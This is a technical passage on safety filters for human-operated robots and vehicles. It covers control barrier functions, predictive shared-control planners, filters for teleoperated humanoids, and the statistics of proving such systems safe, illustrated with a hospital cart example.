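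Blending can still be useful when the driver reacts correctly but too weakly. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) reports a test on a closed road in which an obstacle suddenly appeared in poor visibility. The system combined the driver's steering with its own, with weights that changed during the manoeuvre. It compensated for the driver's weak reaction, then reduced the steering so that the car straightened sooner. The car travelled 4.5 m further in six seconds than with the driver alone. The test covers only one scenario and does not show what happens when the driver and the system choose opposite sides.

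Switching avoids the problem because it never averages the two inputs. But Schwarting and colleagues object that systems which act only at the edge of danger tend to toggle between the inputs, and that the edge is hard to calculate outside simple situations. For the cart at top speed, the edge is its braking distance from a standing visitor. A porter holding the lever forward would notice nothing until that point. The cart would then brake as hard as it can, and the porter walking behind might run into it.

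### Following the nearest safe command

With constrained correction, the porter still chooses which side to pass on. If the porter steers 20 degrees to the left, the cart does the same. If the porter steers only 5 degrees to the left, the filter increases the angle to just over 15 degrees, the smallest angle that clears the visitor on that side. The filter can do this without guessing where the porter is going.

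Roboticists developed the forerunner of this approach, *safeguarded teleoperation*, in the 1990s for planetary rovers. A distant operator drove the rover directly, and onboard software stopped it or overrode any command that would have led it into a hazard. Later filters keep this division of work but usually make graded changes to the command. They differ mainly in how they determine which commands are safe.

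### The control barrier filter

A *control barrier function* is a number *h* that measures the robot's safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. If the cart should stay at least 30 cm from any obstacle, and *d* is the distance to the nearest one, the margin is

*h* = *d* − 0.3 m

A filter that merely required *h* to stay at or above zero would allow any speed until the cart reached the boundary, where it is too late to brake. The barrier filter therefore limits how fast the margin may shrink:

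*ḣ* ≥ −*αh*

Here *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h*, and *α* is a constant, in units of 1/second, that the designer chooses. The rate at which the margin may shrink falls as the cart nears the boundary, and is zero at the boundary. If the margin always shrinks at the fastest permitted rate, it follows the curve *h*(0)e<sup>−*αt*</sup>, which approaches zero but never reaches it. So a cart that starts with a positive margin and obeys the condition keeps a positive margin.

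When the cart drives straight at a visitor who is standing still, the margin shrinks at the cart's speed *v*, so *ḣ* = −*v*. The condition becomes

*v* ≤ *αh*

which is a speed limit that depends on distance. In every control cycle, the filter measures *d*, calculates *αh* and compares it with the speed that the porter's lever demands. If the lever demands less, the command passes unchanged. If it demands more, the filter sends *αh*, the nearest speed that the condition allows.

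The value of *α* determines when the filter first acts. With *α* = 1 per second, a cart at 1.5 m/s reaches the limit when *h* is 1.5 m, at a distance of 1.8 m. From then on, its speed has to fall in proportion to the margin, which requires a deceleration of *αv* = 1.5 m/s². The cart can brake at only 1 m/s², so it would exceed its speed limit for a while. It would still stop in time, because it needs 1.125 m and has 1.5 m.

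With *α* = 2 per second, the filter would first act at 1.05 m, which is less than the cart's braking distance, so the cart would hit the visitor at about 0.4 m/s.

The brakes can deliver the required deceleration only if *α* is no larger than the braking deceleration divided by the top speed, here 1/1.5 = 2/3 per second. At that value, the filter first acts at 2.55 m and never requires more than 1 m/s². *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, treats robots with limited actuators as a separate topic for this reason.

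The table compares the barrier's speed limits with √(2*ah*), the highest speed from which the cart can stop before the 30 cm boundary. Speeds are in m/s, and "none" means the limit is above the cart's top speed.

| Distance *d* | Margin *h* | √(2*ah*) | Barrier, *α* = 1 | Barrier, *α* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 m | 2.25 m | none | none | 1.50 |
| 1.80 m | 1.50 m | none | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.30 m | 1.00 m | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
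| 0.80 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 m | 0.10 m | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

At 1.3 m, the barrier with *α* = 2/3 limits the cart to 0.67 m/s, less than half the speed at which it could still stop. It takes about four seconds to slow the cart from 1.5 to 0.1 m/s, whereas full braking would take 1.4 seconds. So the filter makes the smallest change that its condition allows, but the condition is stricter than safety requires. A porter who has to park the cart close to a bed would probably find this tedious.

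If the visitor walks towards the cart at 0.5 m/s, the margin shrinks at *v* + 0.5, and the limit at 1.3 m falls from 0.67 to 0.17 m/s. Below about 1 m the limit becomes negative, so the cart would have to reverse to satisfy the condition.

### Correcting only the dangerous part of a command

The filter is more useful when the command has several parts. Suppose the cart's wheels also let it move sideways, and the visitor stands 1.3 m away. The porter commands 1.2 m/s in a direction 30 degrees to the left of the visitor. This command has a component of 1.04 m/s towards the visitor and one of 0.6 m/s to the side. The filter reduces the first to 0.67 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. The cart slows to 0.9 m/s and moves further to the left, at 42 degrees from the visitor.

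In general, the filter finds the command *u* that minimises the squared difference from the operator's command while satisfying the barrier condition. This is a *quadratic program*, a standard type of problem, and computers can solve it very quickly because the condition is linear in the command. A straight line separates the allowed velocities from the forbidden ones, so the allowed velocities form a convex set even though the free space in the corridor does not.

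The porter still has to choose a way round the obstacle. If the porter drives straight at the visitor, slowing down is closer to the command than any sideways movement, so the cart creeps up to the 30 cm boundary and stays there until the porter steers.

If the operator is remote, the filter has to run on the cart. If half a second passes between the camera taking a picture and the operator's command reaching the motors, the cart travels 0.75 m in that time at top speed. The operator may respond to a visitor who appears to be 2 m away but is now 1.25 m away. A filter on the cart uses the current distance and limits the speed to 0.63 m/s. *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering* (2025) proposes such a filter for remotely driven road vehicles. It adds a predictor to compensate for the delay and a second component that corrects for differences between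 commanded and actual acceleration. Its developers built a simulator to test it with different delays.

A barrier can also limit the machine's contribution instead of the person's. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a system adds assistance to a pilot's command, and the filter adjusts only the assistance. It calculates how the safety margin would change under the pilot's command alone, and then how much the assistance adds to that change. The filter never reduces the pilot's command, so safety depends on the assistance being strong enough to counteract an unsafe one.

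### Barriers for a car that slides

The porter's lever sets a speed. If it set an acceleration *u* instead, the barrier condition would not contain the command, because the margin changes at the rate −*v* whatever the acceleration is at that moment. The remedy is to apply the rule twice. The first application gives a new margin, *αh* − *v*, which is the amount by which the cart is below its speed limit. The second requires that this new margin, too, shrink no faster than *α* times its own size. For the cart, the result is

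*u* ≤ *α*²*h* − 2*αv*

With *α* = 1.8 per second, this filter starts to slow a cart travelling at 1.5 m/s at a distance of 1.97 m. The braking builds up gradually and peaks at just under 1 m/s². The simple filter with *α* = 2/3 starts earlier, at 2.55 m, and commands full braking immediately.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (2025), Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, most of them at Toyota Research Institute, used the double rule to stop a car from spinning out. Ordinary stability control keeps a car well away from sliding, but skilled drivers can hold a car in a controlled slide, or drift. The same ability could help a safety system when a car hits a patch of snow.

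The safe region in this case is defined by the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, and by the rate at which the car turns. Dallas and colleagues calculated which combinations of the two the car can still recover from if it steers fully against the slide, and fitted an ellipse inside that region. The barrier *h* is positive inside the ellipse. The filter then chooses the changes in steering and wheel torque that are closest to the driver's while keeping the car's state inside the ellipse.

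In one simulation, the driver started a drift with 856 Nm of torque, which was far too much. The filter cut the torque by up to 678 Nm and steered against the slide by as much as 11.4 radians at the steering wheel, almost two full turns. The car kept drifting without spinning out. A minimal correction can thus be very large if the driver's command is far from any safe command.

Each calculation took 39 microseconds on average. Dallas and colleagues then tested the filter with a human driver on a closed course, in a car that imitated driving on a slippery surface, and the filter again kept the car within the safe region. But this barrier contains no information about position, so a second barrier is needed to keep the driver from drifting into a wall.

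For some machines, nobody can write down a suitable *h*. Princeton University's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track* describes a racing-car filter that learns one, as a score for every combination of situation and action. The score estimates how far the car can stay from leaving the track or colliding if it takes that action now. The filter uses the score to compare the driver's action with similar ones, then applies the safe action closest to the driver's. It starts with light corrections and increases them only as necessary. The calculation is similar to the cart's, but the score is a learned estimate, whereas *d* − 0.3 m comes directly from a measurement.

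### Planning nine seconds ahead

The barrier filters for the cart use only the present distance and how fast it is changing, which is not enough for a left turn across traffic. Suppose an oncoming car is 55 m away at 50 km/h, so it will arrive in four seconds, and the turning car needs five seconds to clear the lane. With a boundary of 5 m and *α* = 1 per second, the barrier condition would allow the two cars to approach each other at 50 m/s. They are approaching much more slowly than that, so the filter would let the driver pull out and would act only when the turning car was already in the lane.

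The method of Schwarting and colleagues instead predicts what will happen. At least ten times a second, it plans a path for the next nine seconds and sends the plan's first steering and acceleration command to the car. The plan has 50 steps, ten of 0.1 seconds followed by 40 of 0.2 seconds, so it is more detailed for the first second.

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. One cost term, *J*<sub>h</sub>, grows with the difference between the planned steering and acceleration and the driver's. The other, *J*<sub>t</sub>, describes good driving in general: it is low if the car makes progress, stays near the middle of its lane, and avoids hard control inputs and fast turning. At a point *t* seconds ahead, the planner combines them as

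*J* = 500 *w*(*t*) *J*<sub>h</sub> + (1 − *w*(*t*)) *J*<sub>t</sub>

The weight *w*(*t*) starts at one and decays exponentially, to 10% after half a second and 1% after one second, so the driver's input dominates completely at first. From about 1.35 seconds ahead, the term for good driving has the larger weight.

Schwarting and colleagues assume that the driver will hold the present command, but they give that assumption less weight at each later step of the plan because nobody knows what the driver will do next. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) identify this uncertainty as a general difficulty in combining predictive planning with a human driver, along with the heavy computation. Fading the weight works because the car carries out only the first step of each plan, where the driver's actual input counts most.

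The planner treats safety as a set of hard constraints, which every plan must meet, however closely it follows the driver. The planner covers the driver's car with four discs and draws an ellipse around every other vehicle. The ellipse grows for later steps, because predictions become less certain, and its size also depends on the accepted probability of a collision. No disc may touch an ellipse at any of the 50 steps, and the car must stay within the road.

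At the junction, a plan that starts with the acceleration the driver commands may put a disc inside the oncoming car's ellipse four seconds later. The planner then has to choose a different plan that makes the driver's car wait.

The early nudge comes from *J*<sub>t</sub>. If the driver drifts towards the edge of the road, a plan that follows them exactly now would need sharp steering later, which *J*<sub>t</sub> penalises more than a slight correction now. Strictly speaking, this goes against minimal intervention, since the car could still have been saved later. Schwarting and colleagues mention a version that does not intervene while the driver is doing well, and they leave the effect of both versions on drivers to future work.

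### What the simulations found

People drove the simulated car with a real steering wheel and pedals. The 100 random versions of the left turn varied the other cars' starting positions and motion. No collision occurred, although the drivers deliberately gave commands that would have caused crashes. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues had already tested an earlier version in 50 scenarios, also without a collision (*Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*). But 100 runs cannot rule out rare failures. Even if the true collision rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

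Schwarting and colleagues also measured how much the system intervened in two example runs, one with an aggressive driver and one with a calm driver. They added the system's deviations from the driver's steering and acceleration, so 100% means the driver gave full input on both controls and the system did the exact opposite. The figures cover only those two runs, not the hundred scenarios.

| Driver | Mean intervention | Peak intervention |
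|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 23% | 71% |
| Calm | 3% | 16% |

Turning full acceleration into full braking counts as only 50% on this scale, so at the 71% peak the system must also have changed the steering substantially.

The aggressive driver nearly hit the edge of the road before the junction, accelerated into crossing traffic, and later tried to ram the car ahead and then leave the road. The system stopped the car at the junction and let the driver merge when a gap appeared. It later braked behind the slower car until the oncoming lane was free for overtaking. The calm driver once braked too little and once steered back too late after a lane change, and the system gently corrected both mistakes. Some of these mistakes probably happened because the simulator gave the driver little physical feedback.

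A test on a snowy track was less reassuring. When a stationary obstacle such as a deer suddenly appeared in the lane, the system steered around it but kept accelerating. None of the terms in the cost function rewards slowing down near an obstacle, so a plan that just misses the deer at high speed scores as well as one that passes it slowly. A careful human driver would slow down in case the deer moved.

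Planning is also much slower than a barrier filter. With the simpler of the two vehicle models, each planning calculation took up to 50 milliseconds, more than a thousand times the average for Dallas and colleagues' filter. The comparison is rough because the computers differ and the planner looks nine seconds ahead to steer around traffic, while the filter only prevents a spin.

### Obstacles with more than one way round

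Schwarting and colleagues' planner improves a plan step by step until no small change makes it better. If it starts with a path to the right of an obstacle, it may stay on that side even when a path to the left would be closer to the driver's command. The result is still safe, but the intervention is larger than necessary.

In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) include the choice of side in the calculation. They describe each obstacle as a shape with straight edges. To be outside a rectangle, for example, the robot must be beyond at least one of its four sides. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each side and requires at least one "yes" for each obstacle. It then finds the combination that allows the command nearest to the operator's. In the corridor, the cart would pass the visitor on the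 left or the right, whichever is nearer to the porter's command, and could never end up between the two.

The method plans only one step ahead. To make that safe, Chaubey and colleagues calculate, before the robot starts to move, the combinations of position and speed from which it can stay safe indefinitely, even if disturbances within a known limit push it off course. The filter then only has to ensure that the next step ends in one of these states. A cart 50 cm from a wall and moving toward it at 1.5 m/s would not be in one, because it could not stop in time. Schwarting and colleagues instead repeat their long calculation ten times a second.

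The yes-or-no variables can slow the calculation, since each additional one doubles the number of combinations the solver must try in the worst case. Five rectangular obstacles have 20 sides, which gives more than a million combinations. In a simulated maze with five such obstacles, a calculation still took only 1.8 milliseconds on average, because the solver rarely has to try them all.

Chaubey and colleagues also tested the filter on a robot arm that an operator steered through a maze. The arm held a peg 19 mm wide, and the passages were 32 mm wide, which left 3.5 mm of clearance on each side after a 3 mm allowance for disturbances. Over five trials, the filter corrected commands towards the walls or above the speed limit, and followed the operator almost exactly when the peg was well aligned. The method assumes that the robot's movement follows known linear equations. An ordinary cart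 doesn't quite fit this assumption, because the effect of its forward speed on its position depends on which way it points.

Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, avoid such equations by trying out many commands at once:

1. The program spreads thousands of possible commands evenly over everything the operator could do.
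2. It predicts where each one would take the robot if the operator held it for a short time.
3. It discards every command that leads to an unsafe state.
4. From the rest, it sends the one nearest to the operator's actual command.

A graphics processor can check more than 10,000 such predictions in each cycle, at 100 cycles a second for a simulated balancing robot and 60 for a simulated racing car. The program learns from data how the robot moves, and safe commands may form any number of separate ranges. If the operator's exact command is not among the samples, the filter can change even a safe command by up to half the distance between neighbouring samples.

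The prediction also has to reach far enough ahead. At a constant 1.5 m/s, the cart would travel 0.75 m in half a second, so a half-second prediction would reject that speed only once an obstacle was closer than 0.75 m. The cart needs 1.125 m to stop, so the prediction must cover at least 0.75 seconds.

### Filters for teleoperated humanoids

Recent filters for teleoperated humanoid robots again use the barrier function. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, and the robot copies their arm movements. The operator cannot feel how close the robot's hand is to an obstacle, and the robot's arm never follows its commands perfectly.

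Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, add a reserve to the barrier condition for such errors. For the hospital cart, their version would be

*v* ≤ *αh* − 1/*ε*

where a smaller *ε* gives a larger reserve. With *ε* = 10, the reserve is 0.1 m/s. At *α* = 2/3, the cart would then stop 15 cm before the boundary instead of creeping up to it.

The first test was in simulation. The robot was 20% heavier than the filter's model assumed, and it was commanded to move its hands in circles that would make them hit its body. An ordinary barrier filter prevented about half of the collisions. The version with a reserve prevented all of them at *ε* = 10, as long as *α* was no higher than 30 per second. Above that, the commands began to jitter near the boundary and collisions returned.

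On the real robot, which is 1.8 m tall, an operator moved paper cups past a box on a table and deliberately steered the hand towards the box. With *ε* = 30, the filter kept the hand clear in all four approaches. With *ε* = 50, the hand crossed the boundary in all three, by up to 8 cm. The boundary is defined by spheres around the hand and the box, so crossing it doesn't necessarily mean that they touched. On the cart, the two settings would move the stopping point by only 5 cm and 3 cm. This small difference may not explain the whole result, especially since the operator probably didn't make exactly the same movements each time. Still, the setting needs testing on the actual robot.

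In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), filtering was harder because the robot had to touch something. A Unitree G1 humanoid with a rigid tool on its wrist had to operate one of two neighbouring electrical switches on a wall. The operator first selected the target switch, and the filter removed it from the list of obstacles. The filter kept the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and from the wall below the cabinets.

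In each cycle of about 20 milliseconds, the remaining margin may shrink by at most 35%, which corresponds to an *α* of 17.5 per second. On the cart, a filter with this *α* would first act 8.6 cm before the boundary and require braking at 26 m/s². A light, slow-moving arm can tolerate such late correction.

The filter first checks whether the operator's command already meets all conditions and, if so, sends it unchanged without solving for a correction. It did so in 71% of the cycles in which it had a command to send. It corrected the command in 8% of cycles at one robot position and 27% at another, where the arm started closer to the wrong switch. Because the rate of intervention depends so heavily on position, a low rate doesn't prove that the operator is skilled or the filter unobtrusive.

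In 12 attempts, the operator first tried to operate the target switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The robot never operated the wrong switch, and it operated the correct one ten times. The operator attributed both failures to the arm's limited reach. The tool crossed the 5 cm boundary by up to 1 mm because the arm's measured position lagged slightly behind the command. The switches were not connected to power. In a separate simulation with a push button, all nine runs finished safely with the most complete version of the filter, compared with five of nine without a filter.

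Liu and colleagues' system does take over in one situation. If the tool is at the boundary and the command still points inwards, the system returns the arm to its starting position, and the operator has to recalibrate and restart the system. A barrier filter alone would let the operator keep pushing against the boundary indefinitely, with the tool held 5 cm from the wrong switch. The system returned the arm this way in 11 of the 12 attempts. In the other, the filter could not calculate its conditions and held the arm still for 61 seconds, until the operator requested a return.

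The hospital cart needs a similar rule for a porter who keeps the lever fully forward while a visitor stands in the way. Without one, the cart sets off as soon as the visitor steps aside, because the speed limit rises above 1.5 m/s. A latched stop would prevent this by holding the cart still until the porter releases the lever.

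## What can be guaranteed in each mode, and what undoes the guarantee?

What a manufacturer has to prove depends on what the machine decides by itself. In series autonomy, nobody is at the controls, so the proof has to cover the whole system in its operating conditions. For the hospital cart, those conditions are the floors, ramps, loads, speeds and kinds of people that the manufacturer has planned for. The scanner's protective field covers collisions but not a taped-off ward, a tipping trolley or a lift door, so the manufacturer needs a separate argument for each of these.

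Interleaved autonomy has the same burden whenever the software drives, and every transfer of control has to be safe too. Separate proofs for the two drivers don't cover the switch between them, as Jäger and colleagues found with their two backup controllers. Even a small risk per transfer matters across a fleet. If a cart switches drivers 20 times a day and one transfer in 100,000 injures somebody, a single cart goes almost 14 years between injuries on average, but a hospital group with 100 such carts has one every 50 days. A supervisor placed after the switch makes the proof easier, because its braking rule holds whoever is driving, including at the moment of transfer.

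In parallel autonomy, the manufacturer has to show that the filter prevents harm and that it causes none itself. The second is harder to show than it seems. The manufacturer doesn't need to prove that the cart can find ward 4 or recognise the tape, because the porter does both.

### The trillion-mile argument

Pratt used this difference to argue for the guardian. In the Toyota Research Institute transcript, he starts with a rough estimate of how far Toyota's cars travel. Toyota makes about 10 million cars a year and each lasts about ten years, so about 100 million are on the road. If each is driven 10,000 miles a year, together they cover a trillion miles annually. The best self-driving projects had by then tested their cars over millions of miles, about a millionth of that distance.

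A chauffeur system drives all the time, so over those trillion miles it would have to make no more than a handful of mistakes that injure or kill. Pratt concluded that nobody could deploy one until it worked perfectly, unless its routes were particularly constrained. With a normal driver, a guardian would need to intervene far less than 1% of the time, and its standard is "do no harm". Anti-lock brakes guarantee only that they won't make things worse, not that the driver will avoid an accident, and they have saved many lives on that basis.

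Statistics support Pratt's view that proof is difficult. If a test of *N* miles passes without a harmful mistake, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate of such mistakes is below about three per *N* miles. If "a handful" means five in a trillion miles, demonstrating that rate by driving would take 600 billion miles without a harmful mistake, or more than seven months of driving by every Toyota in the world. Pratt wanted to fill the gap with simulation, but a simulator can only test dangers that somebody has put into it.

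The claim that a chauffeur must be perfect before anyone can use it has held up less well. Waymo's taxis carry passengers even though they crash, at less than a third of the human rate in the study described earlier. Fleet size also matters a great deal. The hospital group's 100 carts run half a million hours a year, or about 1.1 million miles at an average of 1 m/s. The test distance that Pratt found far too small for Toyota would take these carts a few years to cover.

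### When a guardian brakes for nothing

A guardian that misses a danger leaves the driver no worse off than a driver without one, provided the driver hasn't come to rely on it. But a guardian that brakes for no reason does harm, and it has many chances to do so. Although it may intervene less than 1% of the time, it has to decide continuously whether to intervene. If the cart's filter runs 20 times a second, it makes 72,000 decisions an hour. Even if it brakes needlessly in only one decision in a million, that is about once every 14 hours.

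The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated such a problem in the 2018 and 2019 Volkswagen Atlas. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 264 reports of unconfirmed faults, excluding duplicates, for a population of 156,376 cars. They include two crashes and eight incidents with a total of 12 injuries. At least six of the injury incidents seem to have involved no crash, so the sudden braking itself may have hurt people.

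If each car had been driven six years at Pratt's 10,000 miles a year, the 156,376 cars would have covered about 9.4 billion miles. That is one report per 36 million miles, so most owners would never experience a false stop. But over a trillion miles, the same rates would give about 28,000 reports, 200 crashes and 1,300 injuries a year, far more than the handful Pratt would allow a chauffeur. The estimate is crude, and the true number of false stops is probably higher because many drivers don't report them.

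Taken literally, "do no harm" is about as hard to meet as the chauffeur's standard, since the guardian operates over the same trillion miles. Regulators don't take it literally. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amends a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians. In practice, the standard seems to be that the brakes must prevent much more harm than they cause. This is sensible, but to meet it a manufacturer needs to know how often the system prevents a crash and how often it causes one.

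A filter can also cause harm by confusing the operator. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that an operator may mistake a stop for a lost connection and push the joystick in ways that make a collision more likely. In the user study in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, where people steered a robot arm through clutter, goal assistance without a structured safety method tended to increase the number of contacts. Collisions were fewest with the safety method alone.

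### How the failure rates combine

In an invented example, an operator gives one dangerous command per 100 hours, the filter misses one in 100 of these, and every missed command leads to a collision. The result is one collision per 10,000 hours. The table shows the effect of changing the operator's error rate, the filter's miss rate, or both.

| Situation (invented figures) | Dangerous commands | Missed by the filter | Collisions |
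|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 per 100 hours | All | 1 per 100 hours |
| Filter and careful operator | 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Operator relies on the filter | 4 per 100 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 per 2,500 hours |
| Careful operator, shared sensor fault | 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 5 | 1 per 500 hours |
| Reliance and sensor fault | 4 per 100 hours | 1 in 5 | 1 per 125 hours |
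| Reliance, filter switched off | 4 per 100 hours | All | 1 per 25 hours |

When the operator relies on the filter and the sensor is faulty, the filter is hardly better than none. The last row matters for guardians that switch themselves off when a supporting part fails, as Auto GCAS does. An operator who has come to rely on the filter is four times as dangerous when it is off as one who never had it. The cart should therefore slow down when its filter fails, as well as telling the porter.

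Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the operator's errors and the filter's misses are independent, which they aren't if both depend on the same camera. Suppose the camera is dirty 1% of the time. While it is dirty, the operator gives a dangerous command every five hours and the filter misses one in five. The true rate is one collision per 2,000 hours, rather than the one per 7,000 predicted by multiplying the two averages, because most of the misses occur when the operator is making the most mistakes.

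A manufacturer can measure these rates. Showing with 95% confidence that there is at most one collision per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 collision-free hours, which 100 carts accumulate in about three weeks. But reliance may take months to develop, so a three-week trial could end before operators become careless.

### What the proofs take for granted

A mathematical proof that a filter keeps the robot safe depends on certain conditions. Schwarting and colleagues state that their planner avoids collisions and keeps the car on the road up to its planning horizon of about nine seconds, provided that the solver finds a solution and that the system knows the road and the obstacles and can predict other road users well enough. They add that the solver cannot always be guaranteed to find a solution.

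The planner allows for uncertainty about where other vehicles will be, but treats the position of the driver's own car as exactly known. Its threshold for collision probability applies separately to each of the other vehicles at each step of the plan, so it does not give the risk of a whole trip. With a threshold of one in 1,000 and three other vehicles, the risk over 50 steps could be as high as 15%. The real risk should be much lower, because successive steps overlap and the car replans ten times a second.

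The proof also depends on an accurate model of the robot. Suppose the corridor slopes slightly, so the cart always rolls 0.1 m/s faster than its filter commands. With *α* = 2/3 per second, the barrier filter commands zero speed 30 cm from a visitor, but the cart keeps rolling forward. The filter then commands a slow reverse, which cancels the drift and stops the cart 15 cm from the visitor. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of result as a guarantee for a slightly enlarged safe set, which grows with the disturbance. Their reserve restores the 30 cm distance, but only if the slope is no steeper than the designer assumed.

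Padding around obstacles serves a similar purpose. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot with a learned barrier filter got through all ten obstacle layouts, compared with seven for the best planner without a filter. The safety margin sometimes fell slightly below zero, possibly because of an inaccurate model or noisy measurements. The guarantee didn't apply at those moments, but the padding helped prevent a collision.

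Schwarting and colleagues used a simple model of the car, suited to low speeds and gentle driving, in traffic, and a detailed model that includes sliding tyres on a snowy track with stationary obstacles. They did not use the detailed model with moving traffic because the solver sometimes found no solution. Neither model, as used, therefore covers a left turn across traffic on a snowy road.

The brakes also have to be strong enough to carry out the filter's commands. If the cart is 1 m from a visitor at 1.5 m/s, it needs a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² to stop at the 30 cm boundary, but its brakes deliver only 1 m/s². No command satisfies both the distance limit and the braking limit. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, show that two such limits can conflict even when a filter could satisfy each of them separately. They derive a test for such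 conflicts and make them less frequent by including the braking distance in the safety margin. On the cart, a wet floor or a heavy load could cause the conflict again.

A solution that arrives late is useless. With the detailed model, Schwarting and colleagues' slowest calculation took almost 75 milliseconds. That fits within a 100-millisecond cycle, but it is only the longest time measured, not a proven limit. *Layered Safety* (2026) tested the effect of speed by rolling balls at a robot dog at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s. A predictive filter used alone failed because it updated its commands too slowly. Combining it with a fast, simple filter gave the highest success rate in every experiment.

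Even a very fast filter checks the world only at intervals. In *Can I join you?* (2026), autonomous robots avoid one that a person drives, and their filter is designed as if the driven robot stays still between checks. The paper therefore calls the filter "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee". If a cart's filter runs every 50 milliseconds, a porter's trolley approaching at 1.5 m/s moves 7.5 cm between checks, and the designer can simply add that distance to the margin.

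Safety beyond the planning horizon is the condition that Schwarting and colleagues leave most open. A plan may avoid collisions for nine seconds but end in a position where a collision in the tenth is unavoidable. The planner replans before the robot gets there, but nothing ensures that it will find another safe plan. Control engineers call the missing property *recursive feasibility*: if a safe plan exists now, following it always leads to a state from which another safe plan exists.

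The cart can have this property if every plan ends at a standstill. When the solver fails, the cart carries out the rest of its last plan and stops. This works as long as nobody walks into the stationary cart. A stationary car on a motorway is not automatically safe, so ending every plan at a standstill gives a weaker guarantee there. Schwarting and colleagues leave to future work both the cases where the solver finds no solution and what happens after the planning horizon.

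### When the robot misjudges where it is

Many filters assume that the robot's position and surroundings are known exactly. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) tests the effect of errors in a drone's estimate of its state, using 1,000 simulated flights past an obstacle with a radius of 25 cm. A parameter sets the size of the errors, and a value of 0.1 corresponds to a position error of up to about 10 cm in each direction.

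| Filter | Unsafe flights at 0.1 | Unsafe flights at 0.3 | Time per calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Barrier with a larger fixed reserve | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Command safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned reserve | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The standard barrier works well with small errors but fails in more than one flight in six with larger ones. The fourth filter looks for a single command that is safe wherever the drone might be, which is difficult because no single swerve is safe if the obstacle may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Its flights had no collisions, but 2–3% didn't reach the goal in time.

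The last two filters in the table are Rober and colleagues' own. The first assumes the worst case for how the safety margin changes by itself, but uses only the best estimate to choose which way to steer. After each calculation, a quick extra check can confirm that the command is safe for every possible state. The second replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network trained on it. It is faster and less cautious, but has no formal guarantee.

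Researchers tested the learned reserve on a robot dog that estimated its position from its own movements. The estimates fell up to 18% short of the distance travelled, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The dog avoided both obstacles in seven of ten trials with the standard barrier and in all ten with the learned reserve. The three-trial difference could be due to chance, but the recorded paths show that the wrong position estimates caused the collisions.

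An 18% error would be serious for a hospital cart that tracked its position from its wheels alone. After 10 m it would be 1.8 m further along the corridor than it calculated, which is more than its braking distance. The error doesn't affect a laser scanner that measures the distance to the visitor directly, but it does affect any speed limit tied to a door on the map. The designer also has to specify the maximum error for every robust filter. If the designer allows for 10% and the wheels slip by 18%, the robust proof fails too.

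The choice of sensor can matter as much as the mathematics. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a walking humanoid had a collision rate of 0.49 without a filter. The rate fell to 0.30 with a camera-based filter, 0.20 with a lidar-based one, and 0.18 with one that used both sensors. Adding a learned model that predicts what happens next helped the camera version slightly and made the other two slightly worse. Even the best filter left more than a third of the collisions, which is far from a guarantee.

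Another approach makes the robot more cautious by shrinking the region in which it may move as uncertainty grows. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a robot that does this while crossing an intersection as another robot approaches with unclear intentions. It crossed without a collision in all three hardware scenarios. When the other robot moved in a way that none of the prediction models fitted, the region stayed small, and the robot passed with 26 cm of clearance. However, the accepted collision probability was 1%, and confirming that figure by experiment would take about 300 crossings.

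### Late pictures and late commands

If a filter runs on the robot and uses the current distance, its proof still holds when the link between the operator and the robot is slow. But the delay makes the operator give more dangerous commands, which changes the first number in the invented example.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated mobile robot along a route and delayed the joystick's commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds, while brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200. Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, which seems generous because people were already driving worse at 300.

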